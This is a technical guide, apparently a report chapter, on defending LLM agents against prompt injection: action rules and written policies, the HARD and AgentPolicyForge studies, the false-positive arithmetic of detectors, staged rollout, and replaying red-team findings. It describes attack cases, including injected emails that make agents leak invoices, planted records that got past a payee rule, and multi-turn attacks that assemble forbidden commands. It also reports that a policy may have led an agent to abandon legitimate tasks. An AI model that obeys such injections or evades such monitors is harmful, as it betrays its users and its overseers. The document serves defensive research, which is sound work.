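In a test of indirect injections on an agent running Qwen3-32B, 4.2% of attacks succeeded against an existing guard that only classifies actions as safe or unsafe, but the agent completed just 0.6% of users' tasks. With the three-way guard, 6.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 61.6% of the tasks. Compared with no guard, the three-way guard cut average attack success from 74.5% to 10.4% and raised task completion from 28.5% to 68.6% across four agents and two kinds of injection.

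### One call, a sequence of calls or a written policy

An operator can restrict the agent's actions in three ways:

| Form | Invoice example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern on one call | Hold every email to an outside address | Cannot tell a delivery update from a leaked invoice |
| Condition on a sequence of calls | Hold the email only if the agent looked up an invoice first | Needs a trustworthy record of the earlier steps |
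| Written policy in the model's context | Tell the model never to send customer records to an address it found in an email | The model may not follow it |

#### Patterns on one call

A rule that matches a pattern in a single call is the easiest to write and test, but it can still contain mistakes. Invariant Labs, a company that makes security software for agents, published an example meant to catch emails to outside addresses. Its pattern included `@[^ourcompany.com$]`, apparently to exclude the company's own domain. In a regular expression, these brackets match one character that is not in the list, so the rule misses any outside domain that begins with "a", because "company" contains an "a". Another rule on the same page has a correct pattern.

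#### Conditions on a sequence

A condition on a sequence can forbid a combination of steps that are each harmless alone. In an example from *ToolGuardian* (2026), an agent may read a company database and may update a project page on GitHub, but it may not make the update after reading sensitive data. The rule language in Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules* has one arrow for a step that comes at any point after another and a second arrow for a step that follows immediately. The first is usually safer for preventing leaks, because an attacker could get around the second by adding a harmless step in between.

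*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why earlier steps matter. A legitimate run and an attacked run of a banking agent contain the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The final call alone isn't enough to tell the runs apart. In the legitimate run, the money goes to an account number that the transaction lookup returned, belonging to a supplier the user has paid before. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in an email.

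They tested this idea on recorded AgentDojo runs. Rules based only on the type of action, such as "sends money", flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. They then limited two of the rules to recipients who had not appeared earlier in account data or a directory:

| Rule | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
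| Any outgoing email or shared file | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The table's false positive rates come from only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 office runs. Across all the models with recorded runs, the narrower rules removed 75 false alarms in 700 banking runs and 37 in 1,376 office runs.

An attacker can also try to corrupt the record the rule relies on. The first version of the banking rule trusted any payee that appeared in text laid out like an account record. Kekatos and colleagues planted one such line, and 94% of the flagged banking runs then passed as safe. The same attack worked on 99% of the flagged office runs. They fixed this by trusting a recipient only if it came from the response to a lookup the agent itself had made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the rules flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker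 who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still evade the rule.

The invoice rule needs the same protection. The software should take staff addresses and billing contacts from the company's own systems, never from text in an email.

To support rules like these, Kekatos and colleagues recommend logging twelve fields for each step: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, data source, approval, session, the state before and after, and how far the source can be trusted. For example, a rule could use the times and approvals to allow a data export only if the user had agreed to it in the past 24 hours.

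#### Written policies

A written policy goes into the model's instructions, so the model can apply it to actions that nobody listed in advance. The model can also take intent into account, which is hard to express in code. But the attacker is trying to mislead that same model, and no other software enforces its decision.

### Turning failed runs into rules and policies

Ruan and colleagues automated the work of writing both action rules and policies. Their system, HARD, repeats four steps:

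1. **Collect failures.** HARD runs a set of training attacks against the agent and keeps the traces of those that succeed.
2. **Assign each failure.** A language model decides which component should have stopped the attack. It chooses the action rules if the trace contains a dangerous call that a reusable pattern could match with few false alarms. Otherwise, or if its confidence is below 0.55, the failure goes to the written policy.
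3. **Revise the component.** The same language model works through the failures in batches of up to eight. It adds new action rules and keeps the old ones, but it rewrites the whole policy each time, merging related points into general principles.
4. **Redeploy.** The agent runs with the revised components, and the next round begins.

#### How HARD keeps rules narrow

The model writes action rules by following instructions that would also suit a human analyst. It first finds the one call that did the harm. This is often not the last call in the trace, because the agent may go on to check its work or clean up. The model then names the "dangerous operand", the part of the call's arguments that makes it harmful, such as a protected file or the address that receives stolen data.

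If no tool call caused the harm, for instance because the harm was in the agent's reply, the model writes no rule. Otherwise, the rule must match the dangerous operand as well as the tool. It must not match the test's working folder, because harmless tasks use that folder too. Finally, the model checks whether a harmless task would trigger the rule and narrows it if so. For the invoice email, the harmful call is the outgoing message and the dangerous operand is the recipient's address.

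#### Results

Ruan and colleagues tested HARD on tasks it had not used for revision. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and another model, GLM-5.2, assigned the failures and wrote the revisions. The table gives attack success rates. "Best existing defence" is the lowest rate among three hand-written defences for each attack.

| Attack | No defence | Best existing defence | Action rules only | Written policy only | Both |
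|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 66.3% | 36.1% | 53.0% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Indirect injection | 20.5% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9% | 36.5% | 30.8% | 32.7% | 13.9% |
| Poisoned add-on | 60.5% | 39.5% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Adaptive: revised after feedback | 36.1% | 30.1% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| Adaptive: spread over several turns | 30.9% | 24.1% | 26.5% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

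In this study, "direct injection" includes any harmful request from the user. "Poisoned memory" means the attacker has already planted a false instruction in the agent's stored notes.

The written policy accounted for most of the reduction in attack success, except against poisoned memory. For direct injection, action rules alone reduced the success rate from 66.3% to 53.0%, the policy alone reduced it to 16.9%, and the two together reduced it to 12.1%.

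The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for the combined defence: 15.4% for direct injection, 1.0% for indirect injection, 6.7% for poisoned memory and 10.2% for poisoned add-ons. It describes the results as averages of four runs, but an appendix describes them as a single run. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between the policy and the action rules on direct injection is far too large for these inconsistencies to explain.

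With both components, the completion rate for users' tasks rose from 57.8% to 85.9% under poisoned memory and from 49.3% to 95.1% under poisoned add-ons, but fell from 24.2% to 17.8% under indirect injection. With the policy alone, the rate under indirect injection fell to 6.7%. Ruan and colleagues attribute the low rates under indirect injection to the difficulty of the tasks, since no defence exceeded 25%, but difficulty does not explain why the policy lowered them so much. The policy may have led the agent to abandon tasks when it met an injection.

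The choice of model to write the revisions also affected task completion. Against poisoned memory, revisions by GPT-5.5 cut attack success to 20.3% but reduced task completion to 7.2%. Revisions by Claude Opus 4.6 cut attack success to 7.7% and raised task completion to 85.3%.

#### Why the action rules did less

In one case, a user asked the agent to list every program that can run with administrator rights and called this a security audit. The policy made an exception for authorised audits, so the agent accepted the user's claim and ran the search. After one failure, HARD wrote an action rule that recognised and blocked the search command.

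In the other case, the user asked for a software package that secretly steals cloud passwords. The policy led the agent to refuse. The action rule looked for two suspicious terms on the same line, so it missed the malicious code, which had them on different lines.

Many of HARD's action rules match text patterns in commands, so rewording a command can defeat them, just as rewording a prompt can defeat text rules for prompts. The invoice rule avoids this problem by checking the recipient against a list. This difference may help explain why HARD's action rules achieved much less than Progent's, although the two systems were also tested with different agents and attacks.

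#### Adaptive attacks

HARD helped much less when the attacker could revise a direct attack after each failure. With both components, attack success fell from 36.1% to 26.5%, a drop of about eight tasks if the test used the same 83 tasks as the direct-injection test. The undefended rate was lower here than for fixed attacks, so it is safer to compare defences against one kind of attack than to compare results across kinds of attack.

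When the attack was spread over several turns, the policy alone did better than both components together, at 4.8% against 12.1%. In one of these attacks, the user had the agent assemble a forbidden command from harmless-looking pieces. None of the 18 action rules in force matched it, and the policy that had developed alongside the rules did not stop it, but the policy that had developed alone did. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the action rules had handled many of the failures from which the policy could have learned general principles.

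Adding action rules helped mainly against the attacks used to write them. Over five rounds of multi-turn attacks, HARD, using only action rules, grew from no rules to 97. Attack success fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the attacks used to write the rules, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on others.

#### Other ways to reuse failed runs

*AgentGuard* (2026) condenses 461 failed runs of coding agents into 15 written guardrails. Before the agent acts, the system loads only the guardrails relevant to its task, which keeps the instructions short. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) instead stores risky red-team runs as examples. A language model uses these examples to score each new tool result and proposed action, so it can flag an action that resembles an earlier attack without matching it exactly.

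### Training a guard to apply a written policy

An operator can also give the written policy to a separate guard model, which checks each action before it runs, so the agent does not have to police itself. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at AWS, Amazon's cloud company, to train and test such guards.

AgentPolicyForge fills in templates to create policies, such as "each transfer must not exceed $500", for simulated business software. One language model writes some requests that would lead to a violation and some that would not. An agent that has not seen the policy responds with tool calls, and the system runs these in the simulation to help label them. The guard trains on equal numbers of permitted and forbidden calls. In each of ten rounds, the attacking model also looks for new ways to get forbidden calls past the guard.

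The researchers used 698 scenarios to generate training data and 254 others for testing. Every violation in the test used a tool that the policy allowed, so a list of banned tools would have caught none of them. The guard had to detect problems such as an amount that was too high or a record that belonged to someone else.

The first figure in each cell below is for test scenarios from groups represented in the training data, and the second is for scenarios from new groups. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5, and the guard was the much smaller Qwen3-14B.

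| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its instructions | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Untrained guard | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Trained guard | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

Putting the policy in the agent's instructions prevented most violations, which is consistent with HARD's results. The trained guard cut the remaining attack success rate by 40% to 44%, or five to seven percentage points. It also blocked fewer harmless requests than the agent refused, though training roughly doubled or tripled its false alarms.

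A guard is unnecessary for a policy that code can check completely. For example, a single line of code can enforce a $500 limit without mistakes. Shang and colleagues intend the guard for policies that exist only in ordinary language, or for which nobody has written a check. They did not compare it with complete checks in code.

The test was also fairly easy in some ways. Each violation was visible in a single call, the test policies came from the same ten families as the training policies, and the attacker did not adapt to the final guard. On recorded runs from an outside benchmark, the trained guard blocked at least one call in 12 of 18 harmless runs. Those runs averaged about 15 calls, so even a guard that rarely errs on a single call can interrupt many long tasks.

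## Measuring false alarms and releasing a detector

A detector that wrongly flags one harmless request in a hundred can look good in a test where half the items are attacks. In live traffic almost every request is harmless, so nearly all of its alarms would be false. Before a new detector blocks anything, the operator needs a good estimate of its false positive rate and a way to withdraw the detector if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

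### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Let *p* be the share of traffic that is hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Out of *N* requests, the detector flags *Npd* attacks and *N*(1 − *p*)*f* harmless requests. Because *N* cancels out, precision has the same formula as it did for the judges of red-team attacks:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a system receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and the detector catches 95% of the attacks:

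| False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, catching all 100 attacks would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the share of attacks in the traffic.

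Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) made this argument about conventional computer networks. Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector flagged all 20 of those records, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the security officer to learn to ignore such alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate them all.

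Precision measured on a test set does not carry over to live traffic. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) ran the first version of Llama Guard on 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks. Llama Guard caught 85% of the attacks with a precision of 77%, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.1%. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the same rates would give a precision of about 0.8%.

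For agents, the false alarm rate also depends on whether the operator counts single checks or whole tasks. If each check on a harmless task has a false positive rate *f*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *k* checks is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. At 1% per check, a task with 15 tool calls has a 14% chance of an interruption. At 0.1%, the chance is 1.5%.

Nobody knows the share of attacks, *p*, in a new system's traffic. The false positive rate doesn't depend on *p*, so the operator can measure that rate first and then calculate the precision for several plausible values of *p*.

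### How much harmless traffic a test needs

If a detector's false positive rate is *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless samples is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *nf* is about 3. A test with no false alarms therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 samples with no false alarms.

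This limit rises to about 4.7/*n* after one false alarm and 7.8/*n* after three. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that, of 1,805 harmless prompts, JBShield rejected one, GradSafe three and Llama Guard 33. The true rates for JBShield and GradSafe could therefore be as high as 0.26% and 0.43%. The test is large enough to show that both raise fewer false alarms than Llama Guard, but too small to show which of the two raises fewer, or whether either would suit the system with a million requests a day.

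The samples also have to be independent. Thirty thousand copies of one newsletter provide little more evidence than a single copy. A good sample covers different customers and languages and spans enough time to include events such as the end-of-month rush of invoices.

A system that handles a million requests a day collects 30,000 in about 45 minutes, but a support agent that reads 300 emails a day needs 100 days. The agent's operator can reasonably accept a weaker guarantee, because even a rate of 0.1% would mean only about one false alarm every three days. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 emails, or ten days.

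### Testing on the application's own traffic

A false-alarm rate measured on the wrong traffic can be very misleading, even if the sample is large. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the text that agents' tools return. The harmless samples came from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both benchmarks include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attacker, so every output was certain to be harmless, and collected 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench.

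The table shows false positive rates for five of the detectors. "Ordinary text" means web pages, business emails and software documentation. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its outputs.

| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo outputs | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
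| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

ProtectAI v2 did fairly well on ordinary text and very badly on tool outputs, while Qualifire Sentinel did the reverse. PIGuard flagged an output confirming a password change and gave it the highest possible score. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, so a test on similar traffic gives some indication of how many false alarms to expect.

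The format of the input can also affect a detector's false positive rate. Sheltron, another of the detectors, accepts a label for the text's source, and labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. A test should therefore give the detector its input exactly as the live system would.

Detection rates mean little unless they are measured at a false positive rate the operator can accept. Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless samples in a benchmark, then counted the injections it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code, but some of its training data came from the training half of BIPIA. It caught 2.1% on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs, whose training data included injections hidden in tool responses, caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench. The 1% false positive rate in these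 tests is a hundred times the 0.01% that gave 49% precision in the example of a million requests.

Some kinds of harmless text trigger more false alarms than others. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that guardrails commonly misclassified requests to review code. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The false positive rate of one guard, Granite, rose from 1.8% on prompts with one such word to 10.6% on prompts with three.

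Benchmarks built from difficult cases can make a guard look worse than it would in ordinary use. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 26.8% for its guard across several tests, some designed to provoke false alarms. The guard missed 15.6% of harmful items. Over six rounds of added training data, training it to catch more disguised attacks also repeatedly made it flag more disguised but harmless requests.

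Public samples of ordinary use are closer to live traffic, but they are not a substitute for it. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their classifier designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat requests, but both refused a smaller share of Anthropic's own traffic.

### Errors in the labels

Measuring a very low false positive rate also requires very accurate labels. Suppose a team has 30,000 stored prompts marked harmless and wants a rate of 0.01%, which allows three false alarms. If 30 of the prompts (0.1%) are mislabelled attacks, a perfect detector would flag all of them and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten times the target. Swanda and colleagues therefore call a labelling error above the desired false positive rate "unworkable".

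Handling mislabelled prompts can take fairly little work when a team measures false alarms. A person reads every flagged prompt before the team counts it, and the thousands of unflagged prompts don't need a second look. Training is harder to protect because the guard learns from every mislabelled prompt, whether or not anyone later reviews it.

Cisco combines labels from several language models, human reviewers, rule matches and the original sources of its data. Swanda and colleagues argue that a system that relied on a single labelling tool could do no better than that tool. The platform sends reviewers a selection of live detections and near misses, prioritising those that are risky, unfamiliar or likely to affect customers.

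### Choosing between logging, alerting, asking and blocking

A detector with too many false alarms to block traffic may still be useful. The operator can choose a milder response:

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | The user notices nothing | The attack continues, but leaves a record |
| Alert an analyst | The analyst loses a few minutes | The attack may finish before the analyst looks |
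| Ask the user to confirm | The user loses a few seconds | The user may stop the attack |
| Block it | The user loses the request or action | The attack stops |

The choice depends on what each error costs. Let *q* be the precision, *s* the share of attacks that would succeed without the detector, *h* the harm from a successful attack and *c* the cost of blocking something harmless. Blocking is better than doing nothing when

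q × s × h > (1 − q) × c

This example uses invented costs for the same million requests a day. A successful attack does $5,000 of damage, and a wrongly blocked request costs $5. The model resists 99% of attacks on its own, so each blocked attack prevents $50 of damage on average.

| False positive rate | Daily cost of false blocks | Daily harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 | $4,750 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $4,750 |
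| 0.01% | $500 | $4,750 |

Only the detector with a rate of 0.01% should block. If a successful attack did $500,000 of damage instead, all three detectors should block. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* similarly advises, without the arithmetic, that a consumer chat product can tolerate some misses to avoid annoying its users, while a clinical tool should accept more false alarms.

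A system can enforce some rules and use others only to give advice. According to prodnull's *Evaluation Results*, an open-source project tested its rules about sequences of actions on 208,127 real sessions with coding agents. Three of the rules raised at most five false alarms each, and the project enforces them. A fourth flagged 15.8% of sessions, so the project uses it only to give advice. With a single guard model, a system can similarly block the cases that score highest and log those with middling scores.

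#### The limits of asking

Asking the user is a weaker compromise than it looks because people soon stop reading the questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

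The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was arguing for its classifier. The type of question seems to matter. In other figures from Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans when Claude presents a whole plan for approval. A confirmation that appears rarely and shows something worth reading, such as the recipient of an invoice, probably gets more attention than a frequently repeated request to run a command.

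When Anthropic's classifier blocks a risky action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. If a tool result looks like an injection, the system only adds a warning to the model's context. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's figures of a 0.4% false positive rate on real traffic and a 17% miss rate for real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

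Language models that have only a prompt to guide them may be far less suitable for blocking. *SkillHarm* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in agents' add-ons, had two models judge each step of 200 recorded runs:

| Judge | Successful attacks missed | Other runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% to 12% | 40% to 42% |
| Sonnet 5 | 36% to 44% | 14% to 26% |

The "other runs" are those in which no attack succeeded. Some may have contained failed attacks, and blocking those runs would not be entirely a mistake.

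#### Waiting for a second alarm

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It studies policies between these extremes.

One simple policy is to suspend an account only after two alarms. Suppose a harmless user sends ten requests and the false positive rate is 1%. The chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6%, but the chance of two or more is only 0.4%. An attacker who makes ten attempts against a detector that catches 95% of them will almost certainly trigger two alarms.

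This policy works best when attackers need practice and false alarms are independent. A user whose normal work resembles an attack will soon trigger the second alarm. The policy would not have stopped the invoice email, because that attack needed to succeed only once.

### Delay and running costs

Every check also adds time and expense to harmless requests. A check on the user's prompt can run at the same time as the main model, so it adds less delay, but the reply may have to wait for a check on the output.

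The delay a detector adds depends heavily on its type. In prodnull's measurements, checking a rule on actions took less than half a millisecond, and running a classifier took about 16 milliseconds. Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt in the test on 17,297 prompts. The hardware differed, so the comparison is only rough.

A fast check that can only block requests saves little time when it runs before a slow one, as when a string check is joined to a language-model check by "or". *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a signature check of this kind that left the median delay unchanged. The linear probe in Anthropic's final design can also clear requests, and it sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

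False alarms can cost much more than the computing needed to run a detector. *Jev-class models* (2026), from the small testing site Benchmark Heaven, reports prices per 1,000 decisions of about $0.04 for a specialised model and $0.24 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a general language model. At those prices, a million decisions a day would cost about $40 or $240. The decisions were not attack detection, and longer inputs would cost more. If each false alarm cost $5, a false positive rate of 0.1% would cost $5,000 a day, about 20 times as much as running the more expensive model.

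### How Cisco releases rules and models

After Cisco has chosen which attacks to handle, using a priority score and its analysts' judgment, two platforms help it release the new detectors safely. The data platform stores prompts with their labels, rule matches and scores from current and upcoming guard models. The release platform runs several complete versions of the guardrails side by side, each with its own rules, models and logic for combining them.

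Cisco never edits a released version of its detectors. It installs the new version alongside the old one and moves customers over, so it can roll back by sending their traffic to the old version again. Engineers can also fix other parts of the software without waiting for detector tests, because those fixes cannot change a released version's verdicts.

A new rule goes through three environments:

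1. **Internal data warehouse.** The platform scans every stored prompt with the new rule set and reports how the results differ from those of the previous set. Staff inspect the differences.
2. **Staging.** The complete guardrails, including the new rules, scan a large set of prompts. The models haven't changed, so the platform reuses their saved scores, which makes the scan fast and cheap.
3. **Production.** Customers receive the rules gradually. Cisco can add a period in shadow mode, without acting on the new verdicts.

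Inspecting which verdicts changed between rule sets is more informative than comparing total false alarms. If a new rule set stops flagging 40 harmless prompts and starts flagging 40 others, the total stays the same, but some customers' requests will stop working. Reading the changed verdicts is also much less work than reading the whole archive.

#### Why models take longer

A new guard model or a change to the combining logic takes days to weeks to release. Before production, Cisco runs the new and current versions on a selected set of prompts and compares their verdicts. Analysts and the model's owners review the differences, and staff write rules to correct any systematic errors. The new version then runs in shadow mode, and customers move to it gradually if the results are good enough. Cisco looks at changes in the false positive rate, the detection rate and the overall share of traffic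 flagged. A team can also replay its recorded findings at this stage.

The extra time is justified because retraining can change any verdict, including those on requests unrelated to the new attack. An added blocking rule changes only the verdicts on text it matches, and a scan of stored prompts can list most of these changes in advance. The scan can still miss problems for customers who don't allow Cisco to store their prompts.

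#### What shadow mode can measure

Shadow mode puts an upper limit on the false positive rate before anyone reviews the flagged items. If *p* is the share of traffic that is attacks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate, the detector flags *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all traffic. When attacks are rare, *f* cannot be much higher than this share. During a month in shadow mode, Anthropic's final design flagged 0.05% of traffic, so its false positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

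The share of traffic a detector flags is weak evidence of how many attacks it misses. A detector in shadow mode blocks nothing, so the old version has to stay active. Shadow mode also can't show how an agent would behave after a block. If a rule would have held an agent's third action, the agent's later actions come from a run that the rule would have interrupted. Gradual release to real customers is the first test of how the agent behaves after a block.

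Swanda and colleagues write that production use has validated the platform, but they publish no detection rates or false alarm rates. The process is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell how many bad releases it has prevented.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Swanda and colleagues cite a failed update by the security company CrowdStrike as a warning about mass false positives. The failure was actually a software crash, which makes the warning broader, because a rule can do great damage without producing any false positives.

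CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor on their computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike treated files of new detection patterns, called Rapid Response Content, as configuration data rather than code, and did not release them in stages.

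CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch introduced that February. A new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests and the first four releases accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never read a 21st value. On July 19, a new pattern required a particular value in that field. The program that checked patterns before release was also built for 21 values, so it approved the file. The sensor then read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

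CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The update affected 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*). Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. About 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again by July 29.

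The company had relied on the pattern checker, the tests from March and the success of the earlier releases, but those releases had not used the faulty field. It now tests every new pattern in its release system, not only the first of each type. New patterns go to a small trial group and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step. Customers can choose when and where to install them.

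A faulty text rule on a company's server is unlikely to crash its customers' computers, but it could block every request or make the service hang. A staged release limits the damage. If CrowdStrike had first released its faulty update to only 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Small increases in false alarms are much harder to detect with a small group. In the system with a million requests a day, a 1% group sends 10,000. A rule that blocks everything would be obvious within minutes, but a rise in the false positive rate from 0.01% to 0.02% would add only one false alarm a day. Detecting that rise takes a longer trial or shadow mode on all traffic.

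## Checking live detectors against the test suite

A detector can stop working without anyone noticing, because a lack of alerts can also mean that nobody is attacking the system. To find out whether the detector still works, the team can replay attacks recorded during testing and check whether the live system flags them.

### Linking findings and detectors

Each finding should name the detector meant to catch it, and each detector should name the findings that justify it. For the support agent, part of the list might look like this:

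| Finding | Detector meant to catch it |
|---|---|
| A: hidden text has the agent forward invoices | Hidden-text rule, outgoing-invoice rule |
| B: a fake order from the finance director has the agent email invoice details | Outgoing-invoice rule |
| C: hidden text has the agent delete a customer's account | Hidden-text rule |
| D: a fake order has the agent delete a customer's account | None |

The list shows that no detector covers finding D. It also helps the team decide whether to remove a detector. If the hidden-text rule starts flagging newsletters, the team can see that removing it would leave finding A covered but not finding C. If a developer takes away the agent's ability to delete accounts, the team no longer needs any rule for findings C and D.

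Google keeps a central catalogue of vulnerabilities for its Workspace products. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that staff reproduce each new vulnerability, check it for duplicates, label its technique and impact, and assign it to an owner.

Merging rules can break the links between rules and the findings they came from. An older version of *Adaptive Guardrails*, Promptfoo's documentation for a product that writes rules from red-team results, shows a source for every rule, either the number of a finding or the word "manual". The product also merges overlapping rules, and Promptfoo advises customers whose guardrail misses an attack to check whether the relevant rule was merged into a broader one. A merged rule should list the number of every finding it came from.

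### Replaying findings through the whole system

The team should replay its findings after any change to the model, system prompt, tools or rules. These tests should cover the software around the detector as well as the detector itself, because the fault may lie in either. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library for adding detectors to an application, list a fix that lets the library read the responses of a newer guard model, Nemotron 3.5. Without such a fix, a guard model's response can be correct but unreadable to the software that receives it.

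A full replay puts the hostile email in a test mailbox and lets the agent fetch it as it would in normal use. The test system should match the live one but use invented customers and a harmless destination address. The team then records separately whether the system stopped the attack, logged it and alerted anyone:

| Stopped | Logged | Alerted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The detector worked |
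| Yes | No | No | The model ignored the injection, and the detector missed it |
| No | Yes | Yes | The detector recognised the attack but did not block it |
| No | Yes | No | The detector only logs, or the alert failed |
| No | No | No | The detector missed the attack |

A test that records only whether the attack stopped would count the second row as a success for the detector. The next model might be less resistant, and then nothing would stop the attack. A tutorial from Arize, a company that makes monitoring software, avoids this miscount by recording the guard's decision and the attack's success separately.

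Google measures a detector's contribution by running the same attacks with and without it. If 30 of 100 attacks succeed without the detector and 6 succeed with it, the detector prevented about 24 successes. A team that ran only the second test might credit the detector with stopping all 94 failed attacks, although about 70 of them would have failed without it.

Attacks that work only some of the time need several replays. If an attack succeeds in a share *s* of runs, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row with no defence is (1 − *s*)^*n*. The invoice email worked in about 70% of runs, so three failures in a row would happen by luck 2.7% of the time. For an attack that works in 10% of runs, the team needs 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Checking whether a text rule flags an attack takes only one replay, because the rule always gives the same result for the same text.

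The replay should also cover detector failures. Promptfoo's service can return "error" instead of a decision, and the company tells developers to choose how the application handles it. The team also needs to record which version of the rules it tested. Promptfoo keeps using the saved version of a guardrail until someone regenerates it, so a team could add new findings and unknowingly run the replay against the old rules.

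### Testing on attacks the detector has not seen

Replaying the original findings shows that a detector still does what its author intended, but not how it handles a different version of the attack. For example, the first draft of the invoice rule, which matched the original email word for word, would pass every replay of that email.

Two tutorials from Red Hat (2026), a software company, show how testing a detector on familiar examples can mislead. The author wrote 35 regular expressions to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks, and they classified all five obvious test prompts correctly. But they missed all four of the author's subtler attacks and blocked four harmless prompts that contained similar words, including one from a user who wanted to turn off a webcam filter.

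Red Hat next ran the expressions on public sets of labelled prompts, along with ProtectAI v2, a small trained classifier:

| Detector | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 regular expressions | 16.5% | 3.3% | 14 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 82.3% | 2.3% | 45 ms |

The classifier's low false positive rate applies to prompts like those in the test. In Liu's tests, it flagged a much larger share of the harmless text that agents' tools returned. The unseen examples therefore have to come from the point in the system where the detector will run.

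The test suite also has to include harmless inputs. Red Hat points out that a guard that blocks everything scores 100% on a test made only of attacks.

#### What to hold back

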